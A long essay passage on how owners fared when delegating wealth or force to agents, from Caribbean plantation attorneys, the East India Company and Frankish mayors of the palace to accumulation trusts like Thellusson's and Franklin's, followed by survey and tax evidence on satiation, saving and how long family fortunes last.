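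The records overstate this loss. In *Hidden Wealth*, Cummins estimates that English elites conceal about 20% of what they leave to their heirs. Correcting for this concealment removes at least 40% of the recorded fall in the richest 10%'s share of wealth.

Many heirs of the old aristocracy are still rich. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* finds that from the 1980s the value of peers' estates recovered to Victorian levels after inflation, though not relative to the rest of the economy. The average peer has never needed to work. An heir who wanted only a comfortable life would have had no reason to mind the relative decline.

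English dukes were among the luckiest rentiers, so they are a poor basis for judging the rest. Owners elsewhere lost far more, for political reasons. In 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in Russia without compensation, which reduced both the level and the share of landowners' wealth to zero. In Ireland, under an act of 1903, the government lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords, who lost their estates but received cash.

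### Absentee plantation owners and their attorneys

Many British owners of Caribbean sugar plantations lived in Britain, supported by the labour of people they enslaved. They gave a local manager, called an attorney, the legal power to act for them. The attorney directed the overseers, shipped the sugar and reported by letter. Overseers forced the enslaved people to work, so the more productive managers were often those who used coercion more effectively.

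Owners could check on their attorneys by visiting their estates or sending someone else. Hugh Perry Keane, who complained of "villainous mismanagement", visited his estate on St Vincent twice. James Adam Gordon sent a special attorney to inspect his estate there in 1824 and received a very critical report.

Writers had made such complaints since at least the 1770s, and the historian Eric Williams later called absentee ownership the curse of the Caribbean. More recent historians disagree. Higman, in *Plantation Jamaica, 1750-1850*, describes a transatlantic hierarchy of managers and argues that attorneys who wanted to keep their professional reputations served owners well. Jamaican estates under attorneys in 1832 were less likely than others to have failed by 1847. But as Higman recognised, attorneys ran the estates with the best land, so the survival of those estates doesn't prove that attorneys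 were better managers.

Smith and Forster (2018), in *‘The Curse of the Caribbean’?*, collected records of 108 sugar estates on St Vincent and the Grenadines from 1814 to 1829. Estates under agents produced more sugar on average, but mainly because owners of large, successful estates were more likely to hire an agent and leave. On 46 estates, management changed between owners and agents at least once. When Smith and Forster compared each estate with itself over time, they found no reliable difference between management by owners and by agents.

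An owner might still have chosen to hire an agent just as the estate was about to do well or badly. Smith and Forster therefore looked at eight estates where an agent had to take over because the owner in charge died without a successor. Output dipped on some of them around the time of the death but did not stay lower. Eight estates are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

The records cover output and the revenue it would have earned, but not costs or profits. An attorney who produced as much sugar as the owner would have, but overpaid friends for supplies, would look as good as the owner in these records. So the study is good evidence that agents could run an estate, but little evidence of how much of the income they passed on to owners. Some attorneys accumulated wealth of their own. Simon Taylor, who managed Golden Grove in Jamaica for an absentee, became one of the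 richest men on the island.

The owners lost their wealth mainly through reform, rather than through betrayal by their attorneys. Their claims depended on a law that treated people as property. Parliament abolished slavery in 1833 and paid the owners £20 million in compensation, while the people they had enslaved received nothing and had to work for them as "apprentices" until 1838. Griffith-Hughes (2003) argues that Jamaican planters bear much of the blame for the collapse that followed, because they tried to coerce the apprentices and drove them off the plantations. Market competition added to the losses after Parliament began removing the tariffs that protected colonial sugar in 1846.

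### The East India Company and its servants

The East India Company, founded in 1600, belonged to shareholders in London. Its directors depended on ship captains and on resident merchants in Asia, whom the Company called its servants. A voyage took six to eight months, so the directors could wait more than a year for an answer to a question, and years could pass before they punished anybody.

From 1680, the English East India Company gave up trade between Asian ports and left it to individuals. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) traces 4,572 voyages using ships' logs and other records. Many captains who had orders to return to England instead sailed from port to port in Asia, using the Company's ships to trade on their own account. They kept the profits from this trade, although the shareholders had paid for the voyages.

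The captains' private trade also helped the Company. Asian trade had broken up into regional markets with few links between them, and the captains' detours connected these markets. The Company learned more about prices and found alternative suppliers, which protected it when one market failed. Erikson and Bearman credit this network with much of the Company's later commercial success. The Company's owners might have ended up poorer if they had stopped private trade completely. The Dutch East India Company did try to keep its employees out of private trade, and spent a great deal on policing them.

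Private trade also gave employees more to lose if the directors dismissed them. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, found that the Company enforced its contracts mainly through the right to trade privately and the threat of dismissal, while salaries and the bonds that employees posted did little. Suppose a merchant made £1,000 a year from private trade and expected ten more years in the post. Dismissal would cost him up to £10,000, far more than he would gain by stealing £2,000.

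This restraint weakened after 1757, when the Company's army won control of Bengal. An employee who could make a fortune in a few years, and wanted to go home anyway, had little reason to fear dismissal. Robert Clive, who commanded the army, received £234,000 from the new ruler he had helped to install.

Employees of the East India Company often sent their fortunes home through the Company itself. They paid money into its treasury in Bengal in exchange for bills that the Company had to pay in London. The directors set limits on these bills in 1768 and 1769, but employees in Bengal far exceeded the limits, according to *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009). The owners therefore had to find cash in London for debts their employees had created. Poor records made the problem harder to control. *From Ledger to Budget*, a history of British finance in India, reports that the Company's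 bookkeeping never reached the standard its head office demanded.

The Company's finances collapsed in 1772, and Parliament began to regulate it the following year. By then, many people feared that "nabobs", employees who had come home with enormous fortunes, would bribe their way to an unbeatable bloc in Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion*.

The captains' private trade faded for other reasons. The Company's conquests gave it the means to control its ships, and competition from other traders made the detours less profitable.

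The East India Company's shareholders did surprisingly well. When Parliament ended the Company's commercial business in 1833, it guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year, funded by Indian taxpayers. The government later bought them out at twice the face value of their stock, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874. The shareholders had lost control of an empire but kept a comfortable income, which is roughly the bargain a satiable owner might choose, although they got it because a state was willing to make Indians pay for it.

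### Rulers who delegated force

Landowners and shareholders could turn to a state for help against a dishonest manager. A king who hands over his army can't.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, relied on an official called the mayor of the palace. The mayor began as the head of the royal household and gradually took charge of royal lands, appointments and the army. Several kings inherited as children, which left the mayors in control for years at a time. Each Frankish kingdom usually had its own mayor until Pippin of Herstal defeated his western rival in 687.

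Pippin's family then ruled in the kings' name for more than 60 years. When the king died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel did not appoint a new one. In 751, Charles's son, Pippin the Short, deposed the last Merovingian and sent him to a monastery.

The royal title had long protected the dynasty. About a century earlier, a mayor called Grimoald had put his own son on the throne, and rivals had Grimoald killed. As long as other nobles would punish a mayor who took the title, mayors found it safer to keep a king. The kings may not have lived well, though. The biographer Einhard described the last of them as owning a single poor estate and travelling by ox-cart, but Einhard served the family that had replaced them and had a strong reason to make them look useless.

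After other troops deserted him, al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, tried to secure loyalty by buying about a thousand Turkish slave soldiers, or mamluks, and training them as an elite regiment. They had no relatives in Egypt and owed their position entirely to him. They seem to have served him faithfully until he died in 1249, during a war against French crusaders.

Their loyalty didn't pass to his heir. His son Turanshah arrived from abroad and began giving important posts to his own followers, and in 1250 the regiment killed him. Its officers kept a child of the old dynasty as nominal joint ruler for a few years, then removed him. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

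Both stories are famous because the delegates won, but delegating force didn't always end a dynasty. The Ottoman sultans also relied on slave soldiers, the Janissaries, who were dangerous to individual sultans. They murdered Osman II in 1622, but they replaced him with another member of his family, which kept the throne until 1922. In 1826, Mahmud II used newly trained artillery to destroy the Janissaries.

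### Audit, kinship, rivals and courts

Audits worked best where owners could count what the manager produced and the asset couldn't move. Rents and barrels of sugar met this test fairly well, but the profits of a ship on the other side of the world did not. An audit is no use for an army, because soldiers look the same whether they are ready to defend the king or depose him. Most of the evidence for honest stewardship therefore comes from the assets that were easiest to watch, and a delegate that constantly moves a fortune into new businesses would be much harder to follow.

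Kinship had mixed effects. Many of the business fortunes of 1928 belonged to families who ran their own firms, which reduced the gap between owner and manager. But when 59 family firms merged into the Calico Printers' Association in 1899, the new company had 84 directors, each determined to protect the firm he came from. Al-Salih tried to avoid competing loyalties by choosing soldiers without local families, but they became loyal to one another.

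Rivalry among managers gave owners more protection, if the owners could replace a manager. An attorney could lose a plantation to another attorney, and the Company could dismiss a merchant and send a new one. The Merovingians lost this protection when one mayor's family defeated the others. Attempts at replacement can also come too late. Turanshah tried to replace his untrustworthy delegates, as an owner should, but they were already strong enough to stop him, and they killed him. Mahmud II succeeded because he built another force before he moved against the Janissaries.

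Courts were probably the most important protection, though these cases can't prove it, because owners who had courts usually also had accounts and replaceable managers. A steward who refused to hand over the rents could expect to lose in court and then face officers he didn't command. The mayor of the palace had no such authority above him. According to Frankish annals, Pippin the Short did ask the pope, before taking the throne, whether a man without power should be called king. The pope, who needed an ally with an army, ruled in Pippin's favour.

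## Trusts and endowments built to accumulate for centuries

The courts that could make a steward hand over the rents also enforce trusts, in which trustees own property but may use it only for the beneficiaries the founder has chosen. The founder can tell the trustees to pay out the income every year or add it to the capital. A trust that requires them to add it to the capital for a long fixed period is called an accumulation trust, and it is the closest precedent for an agent told to grow a fortune while its owners wait.

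Trustees owe the beneficiaries a duty of loyalty. They may not buy a house from the trust for themselves, borrow its money or steer its business to a firm they own. A trustee who does generally has to give up the profit, even if the trust lost nothing. This makes disloyalty easier to prove than in most agency relationships, because the beneficiary only has to show that the trustee profited, not that he was lazy or dishonest. But someone has to bring the case, and the people with the most to gain from an accumulation trust may not be born for decades. The living relatives who could watch the trustees would often rather have the money now.

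Under the English rule against perpetuities, which American states inherited, the owner of an interest in property must become certain within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. If a founder chose a newborn granddaughter as that person in 1900 and she died in 1985, the deadline would be 2006. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) explains that once the period ends, the beneficiaries can close the trust and divide the property, whatever the founder wanted. The rule exists mainly to limit "dead hand" control, since nobody can foresee what will make sense a century after their death.

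### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and banker who had lent heavily to Caribbean plantations, died in 1797. He left his three sons and three daughters comfortable sums and put the rest, about £600,000, in trust. The trustees had to buy land in England and use the rents to buy more, until his sons and the six grandsons who were alive or in the womb at his death had all died. None of them could receive any of the accumulated fund, which would go to the eldest male descendant of each son.

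According to the Scottish Law Commission, the report of the first court case included a forecast that the trust would grow to more than £19 million if it lasted 70 years and earned 5%. Other forecasts were as high as twice that. Thellusson's family sued. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, disliked the will but upheld it in 1799, then introduced a bill to stop anyone from copying it. A supporter of the bill warned of "danger and injury" to the state if one person owned so much. Landowners may also have disliked the idea of bankers' trusts buying up the countryside. The Accumulations Act 1800 passed by 50 votes to 3. It limited accumulation to one of four periods, such as the founder's lifetime or 21 years after the founder's death, but did not apply to Thellusson's trust.

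The last of the nine died in 1856. By then, £600,000 growing at 5% a year would have reached £10.7 million. Historians' estimates of what the heirs received range from a little over £500,000 to just under £1 million.

Legal costs can't be the main reason the Thellusson fund fell short, although contemporaries blamed the lawyers. The case ran for about 60 years and produced more than 950 court orders. In an 1833 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, Sir Robert Peel put the cost of law and management since Thellusson's death at £178,827, or about £5,000 a year. A fund of £600,000 that earned 5% and lost £5,000 every year would still have reached about £9 million.

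The larger problem was that the trust never earned 5%. Its income at Thellusson's death was nearly £20,000 a year, or 3.3% of £600,000. Annual costs of £5,000 would have left 2.5% to reinvest, enough to produce about £2.6 million by 1856. The rest of the shortfall must have come from losses of capital, money spent on other things, or an inflated starting value.

*Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010) describes several such losses. The family had valued Thellusson's business premises at £10,000, but they fetched £3,000. The trustees also inherited a claim on a Grenada plantation worked by enslaved people. Its owners owed £83,286, and the trustees sold it in 1820 for £3,000. By 1834 they had spent £734,000 on 22,500 acres in England, often paying above-average prices to round out existing estates. They made two-thirds of these purchases by 1818,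 many of them while war kept food and land expensive. They had little interest in farming and managed the estates without much of a plan.

Two of the three original trustees were relatives of Thellusson's wife. In 1833 an MP told the Commons that the family had directed all the land purchases for its own convenience. The trustees also had to keep up Thellusson's mansion at Brodsworth in Yorkshire, where his son Charles could stay for part of the year. In 1810 the court approved nearly £4,700 for furniture, china and the like. Living relatives therefore got some use from a fund Thellusson had meant for people not yet born. One of the eventual heirs spent his inheritance at Brodsworth, where he built a new house.

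### Benjamin Franklin's two funds

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship, and relend the repayments. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and let the rest grow for another hundred years, to £4,061,000.

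Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* gives the actual sums. Boston had $391,000 after the first century. Philadelphia had $172,350 in 1907, when it gave $133,076 to the Franklin Institute, a science museum, and kept about $39,000 invested. The growth rates below treat £1,000 as $4,444, its value when Franklin died.

| Fund and period | Value if it had grown at 5% a year | Actual value | Actual yearly growth |
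| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thellusson, 1797–1856 | £10.7 million | Under £1 million | Under 0.9% |
| Boston, first century | $584,000 | $391,000 | 4.6% |
| Philadelphia, 1790–1907 | $1.3 million | $172,350 | 3.2% |
| Philadelphia, 1907–1990 | $2.3 million | $2 million | 4.8% |

Boston did better because it stopped following Franklin's instructions. Franklin meant the loans both to help tradesmen and to make the money grow. As apprenticeships died out and fewer people qualified for the loans, Boston put growth first and moved the money into other investments. Philadelphia kept to the aim of helping people and went on lending to individuals, later mostly for home mortgages. Bruce Yenawine, a historian quoted by My Money Blog, thought Philadelphia's choice was closer to what Franklin wanted.

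Boston's fund could still have earned more. BenefitsPRO (2017) reports that it grew by 75% in the 1950s, while the Schoellkopf Fund, a private trust, grew by 285%. The article attributes the gap partly to public officials managing Boston's fund. That is possible, but shares did exceptionally well in the 1950s, so the gap may just reflect how much of each fund was in shares.

Philadelphia's fund almost matched Franklin's 5% in its second period, but American prices rose roughly fourteenfold between 1907 and 1990, so the fund could buy only three or four times as much as before. The American economy grew more than 150-fold in dollars over the same years, so the fund's share of it fell by about two-thirds. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) makes the same point about longer trusts, that a fund can become enormous and still be small beside the economy if the economy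 grows as fast as the fund's returns.

When the 200-year term of Franklin's trusts ended, people in Boston and Philadelphia argued about how to use the money. Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, put the Boston fund at about $4.5 million, and the state's highest court had to decide how to divide it between city and state. Philadelphia first planned to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism. After protests, a panel recommended training in trades and applied science, which Franklin would probably have preferred.

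### Jonathan Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and investor, believed that governments could live on endowments instead of taxes. From 1936 to the 1950s he signed about 186 agreements to create trusts that would last 500 or 1,000 years, mostly with his own children as trustees. The capital would finally go to the state of Pennsylvania, which he chose because he thought its courts would be friendlier than New York's. *The Methuselah Trust of Hartwick College* (2011) cites a 1961 *New York Times* report that one of the trusts, which named Hartwick College as a beneficiary, "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure".

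Such forecasts assumed that the trustees would reinvest everything, but some of Holdeen's trusts had to pay out a growing share of their income. A trust he created in 1945 owed the Unitarians, a religious association, 1/500 of its income in the first year, 2/500 in the second, and so on until 2444. At 5% a year with full reinvestment, a dollar would grow to about $39 billion in 500 years. Under Holdeen's formula it would grow to about $220,000, because on average the trustees would reinvest only half of the income.

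An accumulation trust can gain an outsized share of wealth by earning the same return as other owners and spending less. Sitkoff's argument that its investments must beat all others, which is nearly impossible, is therefore too strong. A fund that starts with a millionth of all wealth and grows at 5% while total wealth grows at 3% would take about 700 years to approach the whole. Thellusson's trust was far too short for that. Holdeen's longest trusts had long enough terms, but no real economy could keep paying a fund 5% as it came to own nearly everything.

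Holdeen's trustees were casual but effective. The tax authorities claimed that the trusts were really a family bank, and *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (United States Tax Court, 1975) describes some of the evidence. In January 1954, a son-in-law owed $149,000 to a trust whose assets that year were about $270,000, though the debt was gone by June. One daughter called some of the trusts' buildings "junk". The judge nevertheless found that the trusts were genuine and that Holdeen had not controlled the trustees, apart from some early trusts whose income counted as his for a time. Although the trust that made the large loan paid its ordinary income to the family, it grew by about 10% a year between 1951 and 1956, excluding a gift.

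The courts stopped the accumulation. In 1964 Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a charity's 400-year accumulation as unreasonable, because the money would do no good for so long. In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the court applied the same test to five of Holdeen's trusts, which by one estimate had grown to more than $12 million, and held that the orders to accumulate had been void from the start. Holdeen had foreseen this and written that the Unitarians should get any income the trustees couldn't lawfully keep, so the Unitarians received all the income.

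By the time of the appeal, nobody was defending Holdeen's plan. Pennsylvania, which would have received the fund centuries later, disputed only who should get the income already saved. The trustees proposed to "prune" the plan, but the court dismissed their appeal because they had no legal interest of their own. It added that a trustee has no right to take sides between present and future beneficiaries. This neutrality protects beneficiaries from a biased trustee, but it may also leave a trustee unable to defend an instruction to keep the fund growing once living beneficiaries want the money.

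The trusts survived. Courts would not let a charity accumulate income for centuries before spending it, but they were willing to let one keep paying out for that long. Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest* reports that Hartwick College receives about $450,000 a year from its trust. Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust* reports that Pennsylvania's highest court later refused to close a trust for the Virginia Military Institute, holding that the burden of running it separately was not reason enough.

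### Purposes that aged badly

A fund can also last for centuries while its purpose becomes useless. In the Islamic world, the founder of a waqf gave up property, usually land or buildings, so that its income would support a mosque, school, fountain or inn forever. A manager ran the waqf under the terms of its deed, supervised by a judge. Founders could also appoint relatives as paid managers, and rulers hesitated to seize property that the law treated as sacred. A waqf was therefore partly a way for rich families to protect wealth from the state.

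The economist Timur Kuran argued in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) that this arrangement worked well at first but became a burden because managers could change so little. If trade moved away from a road, the waqf that funded an inn there was supposed to keep funding it. Many small waqfs could not easily merge to build a modern water system. Managers and judges found ways around the deeds, such as long leases and property exchanges, but these took effort and invited corruption. In the nineteenth century, governments took over many waqf revenues and set up town councils to provide the services. The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II created a ministry for waqfs in 1826.

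Waqfs usually spent their income, so they show little about how fast a fund can grow. They are better evidence of what happens when a founder tries to prevent drift by fixing every detail. The purpose stayed the same but became less useful, which gave the state a good excuse to take the money.

American foundations have often had the opposite problem. The Ford Foundation's 1936 charter allowed it to spend on almost anything scientific, educational or charitable. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, left the board in 1976 and complained that the staff showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for their work. But the charter was so broad that it is hard to say the foundation broke any promise.

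The Robertson family's dispute with Princeton University was over a much narrower gift. In 1961, Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million to train graduate students for government careers, especially in foreign affairs. Their children sued in 2002, alleging that Princeton had used the money for other things and that few graduates took such jobs. Princeton denied this. By 2008 the fund was worth more than $900 million, and the parties settled before trial. Princeton kept the fund but paid $40 million toward the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new foundation for the original purpose. The managers had made the money grow 25-fold while spending from it for decades, but no one could tell from that excellent record whether they had been loyal.

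### Perpetual trusts and payout rules in 2026

Most of the law that Thellusson provoked has gone. In England, a private trust that took effect on or after 6 April 2010 can generally accumulate income for as long as it lasts, up to 125 years, though charities still face a much shorter limit. The Canadian province of Manitoba abolished its limits in 1983, Jersey followed in 2006, and Guernsey in 2007. South Africa never had a rule against perpetuities or accumulation, and the Scottish Law Commission thought the country had not suffered as a result.

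Tax drove the change in the United States. Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had all dropped the rule against perpetuities for trusts by 1983, but few founders were interested until 1986, when Congress taxed transfers that skip a generation and exempted a fixed sum per person. A perpetual trust could then use the exemption forever. States competed for the business, and Sitkoff counted 20 that had abolished the rule for trusts by 2005. He and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion had moved to such states through 2003. By 2026 most states allowed trusts to last forever or several centuries. South Dakota sets no limit, and Florida has allowed 1,000 years since 2022.

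In 2026 the federal estate tax exemption is $15 million per person, and the tax above it is 40%. If a family would otherwise pay that tax at each of three deaths, a perpetual trust leaves it with 4.6 times as much. A founder with limited wants could put $15 million in a trust, tell the trustees to pay the family a fixed sum, and have them reinvest the rest with no payout minimum. But a trust pays federal income tax at the top rate of 37% once its retained income exceeds roughly $16,000 a year, while a single person reaches that rate only above $600,000. A trust that earned 5% in interest would keep little more than 3%. Trustees can put off much of this tax by holding shares that rise in value and seldom selling them.

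Sitkoff also warned that a state can abolish the rule against perpetuities but leave a separate rule against accumulations in force. A trust might then last forever but have to stop saving its income after about a century. Lawrence Waggoner argues that perpetual trusts may not serve any useful interest of the people who set them up, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. The review also describes lawyers and trust companies as eager for a "client" that will last for generations.

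Charitable foundations face stricter rules. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 taxed their investment income and required them to distribute money every year. The minimum is now about 5% of their investment assets. In the 1972 Pennsylvania case *Whelan Estate*, a charity sought early access to a fund that would have needed 30 to 40 years to reach $100,000, partly because of the new 4% tax.

Because the minimum payout is a percentage of assets, a foundation can't limit its spending to a fixed sum to keep up with a rival. A foundation that pays out 5% a year roughly maintains its size at a 5% return, but would grow by more than 23% a year at a 30% return. Trammell and Patel expect the rule to matter little at very high returns. They add that foundations can largely get around it, for example by giving the money to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that has no payout minimum of its own.

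### Limits from inside and outside

Fees, poor investments and choices made for relatives' convenience kept Thellusson's fund small, and Franklin's Philadelphia fund grew slowly because its managers followed his lending plan. These limits came from how the funds were run, and a cheaper, more diligent trustee could have removed most of them. An AI system that charged almost nothing to manage Thellusson's land and earned 5% would have left his heirs more than ten times as much. Drift from the founder's purpose is harder to classify, since it made Franklin's Boston fund grow faster.

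Holdeen's children were making money when the courts intervened, so the limit on his plan came entirely from outside, and a better trustee would not have saved it. Parliament also acted against accumulation in 1800 based on a forecast, when Thellusson's trust was three years old and had hardly bought any land. The payout minimum and the taxes on income and inheritance are outside limits too, and they apply however loyal the manager is.

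Legislators also loosened the legal limits on these funds partly because the funds' internal limits had kept them small. By the time American states began to compete for perpetual trusts, Thellusson's fund was widely seen as a failure and Franklin's had produced a few million dollars, so legislators had little reason to fear that such a fund would take over the economy. They would have reason to fear it again if a fund came close to its forecast.

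## What data show about saving, family fortunes and managed funds

People remember the trusts of Thellusson and Holdeen partly because they were unusual. Surveys, tax records and fund accounts cover more ordinary owners and managers, and we can use them to estimate roughly how much a fortune loses each year to spending, heirs, taxes, fees and missed investments. Most of these records span only a few decades, and few include many very rich people.

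### Whether people stop wanting more

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work only 15 hours a week, because they would have all they needed. He thought the need to feel superior to others might have no limit, unlike needs that people have regardless of what others own. Output per person has since risen roughly fivefold in Britain and at least sixfold in the United States, in line with his forecast, but British workers still average about 32 hours a week.

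Perhaps people keep working because more money keeps making them happier. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, analysed 1.7 million reports that 33,391 employed Americans made on their phones between 2009 and 2015 about how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000 a year. Kahneman had earlier reported that happiness stopped rising somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. In the joint analysis, happiness levelled off only for the least happy 15–20% of people, at about $100,000. For the happiest 30%, it seemed to rise faster above that income.

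Even the exception for unhappy people is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the $100,000 threshold came from Kahneman's earlier study and was never estimated from the new data. A reanalysis that estimated the shape of the curve from the data found no strong evidence of flattening, and included too few people with incomes above $200,000 to say much about them.

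The logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but it is very shallow. Median happiness was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. If the pattern continued, an owner would have to go from $1 million to $2 million a year to gain another 1.2 points. Kahneman's earlier study found that a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache. These findings compare different people, so they can't show what a raise would do for any of them.

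A later study by Killingsworth extends the comparison to the rich. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthiest groups averaged close to 6. But the study combines separate surveys, and data on the very rich are scarce. According to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, earlier knowledge of them came from 49 people on the 1983 *Forbes* list of the wealthiest Americans.

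Surveys that ask people directly how much they want find much lower limits. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Depending on the country, 8% to 39% wanted as much as they could get. They tended to be younger, live in cities and value power, success and independence.

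Hardly anyone in such a sample has ever had $10 million, so most were guessing what that would be like. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, economists who read the survey raised a related objection, citing American surveys from 1975 to 1991 as evidence that new wants replace old ones as people get richer. Bain and Bongiorno replied in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that this evidence came from highly selective subsets of the data.

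*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to follow 90,731 working-age Americans who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery. It compared winners' earnings before and after the win, and checked the result against people who won later. For every $100 of extra wealth, earnings fell by about $2.30 a year. The fall was $3.10 for winners who already had high incomes and $1.30 for those with low incomes. Winners kept most of the money for later years.

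Swedish lottery winners reacted less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 players, comparing people whose prizes differed only by chance. Winning lowered annual earnings by about 1.1% of the prize for more than ten years. Someone who won $140,000 therefore earned about 5.5% less than the average player.

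Winners in both countries used some of the money to work less, as one would expect if money matters less to people who have more of it. But the median American winner was only $44,000 richer after tax. If winners kept cutting back in proportion to the prize, one earning the sample's average wage of about $35,000 would stop working at a prize of around $1.5 million. Few prizes were that large, and someone who retires on $1.5 million may still want $10 million.

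Patel argued that even if most people are satiable, a few insatiable savers could still become much richer than the rest. If a tenth of owners start with a tenth of all wealth and reinvest a 5% annual return while everyone else spends theirs, that tenth would own 94% of all wealth after a century.

### Why people with enough keep saving

The rich save more than other people on most measures. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, used three American surveys from the 1980s and early 1990s. The one with the most rich households followed 728 working-age households from 1983 to 1989. Measured as growth in wealth divided by income, the median saving rate was 1% in the poorest fifth, 24% in the richest fifth and 51% in the top 1%. These rates include capital gains, the rise in value of things the household already owned, and the figure for the top 1% comes from only about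 a hundred households.

How much more the rich save than the poor depends heavily on whether capital gains count as saving. In another of the surveys, of 2,854 households, Dynan and colleagues could exclude gains on homes and financial assets. The richest fifth's saving rate then fell from 19% to 14%, still far above the poorest fifth's 1%. A study of Norwegian tax data suggests that rich and poor save about the same fraction of their income once capital gains are excluded. But that study ranked people by wealth, which puts thrifty people at the top along with retired people who have stopped saving.

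In *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025) ranked people aged 48 to 62 by lifetime earnings and compared their wealth with those earnings. They used a 2022 survey that deliberately includes many rich households, and they counted pensions and Social Security as wealth. Household wealth was about a quarter of lifetime earnings for the bottom 60% of earners and about equal to lifetime earnings for the top 2%. Excluding unrealised capital gains lowered these ratios to about 0.20 and 0.71, which narrowed the gap but left it large. However, Llanes and colleagues had to reconstruct up to 44 years of earnings from job histories, and a high ratio can reflect good investments as well as thrift.

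In *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016), Saez and Zucman estimated wealth from the investment income on tax returns and found that the richest 0.1% of Americans owned 7% of household wealth in 1978 and 22% in 2012. They attributed the rise to higher top incomes and a widening gap in saving rates. Other economists, using different assumptions about what the rich earn on their investments, have found a smaller rise. Saez and Zucman estimated each group's saving by comparing its wealth from year to year, although people move in and out of the groups. *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, which follows the same households over time, finds that this method exaggerates the differences in saving. It also finds that capital gains make up more than 80% of the saving of the richest tenth.

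Much of the rich's accumulation consists of holding assets rather than selling them. This is encouraging for satiable owners, who can keep up without great thrift as long as nobody persuades them to sell. American tax law helps by taxing gains only when the owner sells. *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* puts the effective tax rate on all gains, including unrealized ones, at only 5%.

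People who already have all they can consume may hold on to their wealth for their children. When Dynan and colleagues added a wish to leave an inheritance to a simple model of saving over a lifetime, the saving rate of high-income people of working age rose from 12.5% to 17.2%, and in old age they hardly ran down their wealth. Fear of large medical bills has a similar effect. But Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

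Saving for children can have a limit, since a parent may want each child to have only a house and an education. The wish for status has no such limit, because it depends on what rivals own. A person who wants to be the richest in town has to keep accumulating for as long as the neighbours do. Someone who wants the power to outbid rivals for a newspaper or keep control of a growing company is in a similar position. Owners who want status or power in this way are insatiable in practice, even if they live modestly.

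### How long families stay rich

The names on lists of the richest people change quickly. The investors Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found only 34 names on both the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, from 1982, and the 2014 list. Many of the others had died, so the count overstates how fast families lose their money. The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that 40% of the people on the 1982 list were the first in their families to run their business, compared with 69% in 2011.

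Many families left the list while getting richer, because the wealth needed to qualify rose quickly. It was about $75 million in 1982 and $3.8 billion in 2025, about 51 times as much. Over the same period the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 55-fold before dividends. A family that put $75 million into those shares in 1982 and spent only the dividends would have had about $4.2 billion in 2025, enough to stay on the list. If the family paid a 40% estate tax once and split the rest between two heirs, each would have about $1.2 billion. Both would have dropped off the list, although each would be about five times as rich as the founder after inflation.

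This example favors passive owners, because American shares were unusually cheap in 1982. But it shows that, in this period, an ordinary investment could match the growth of the largest fortunes. Spending, taxes and children were enough to explain most departures, even without bad management.

The membership of the Forbes 400 changed, but the group's share of American household wealth rose from less than 1% in 1982 to nearly 4% in 2025. Turnover among the richest therefore doesn't stop wealth from concentrating. It also doesn't help a satiable owner, whose share shrinks just as much when newcomers gain as when old families do.

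Families keep their social position much longer than a place on a rich list. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) matched people in Florence's 1427 tax records with 2011 taxpayers who had the same surnames. They found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, so a 10% difference in ancestors' earnings goes with a difference of about 0.4% today. The link was stronger for wealth. Certain families also stayed in certain professions, including law, banking, medicine, pharmacy and goldsmithing, according to VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?*.

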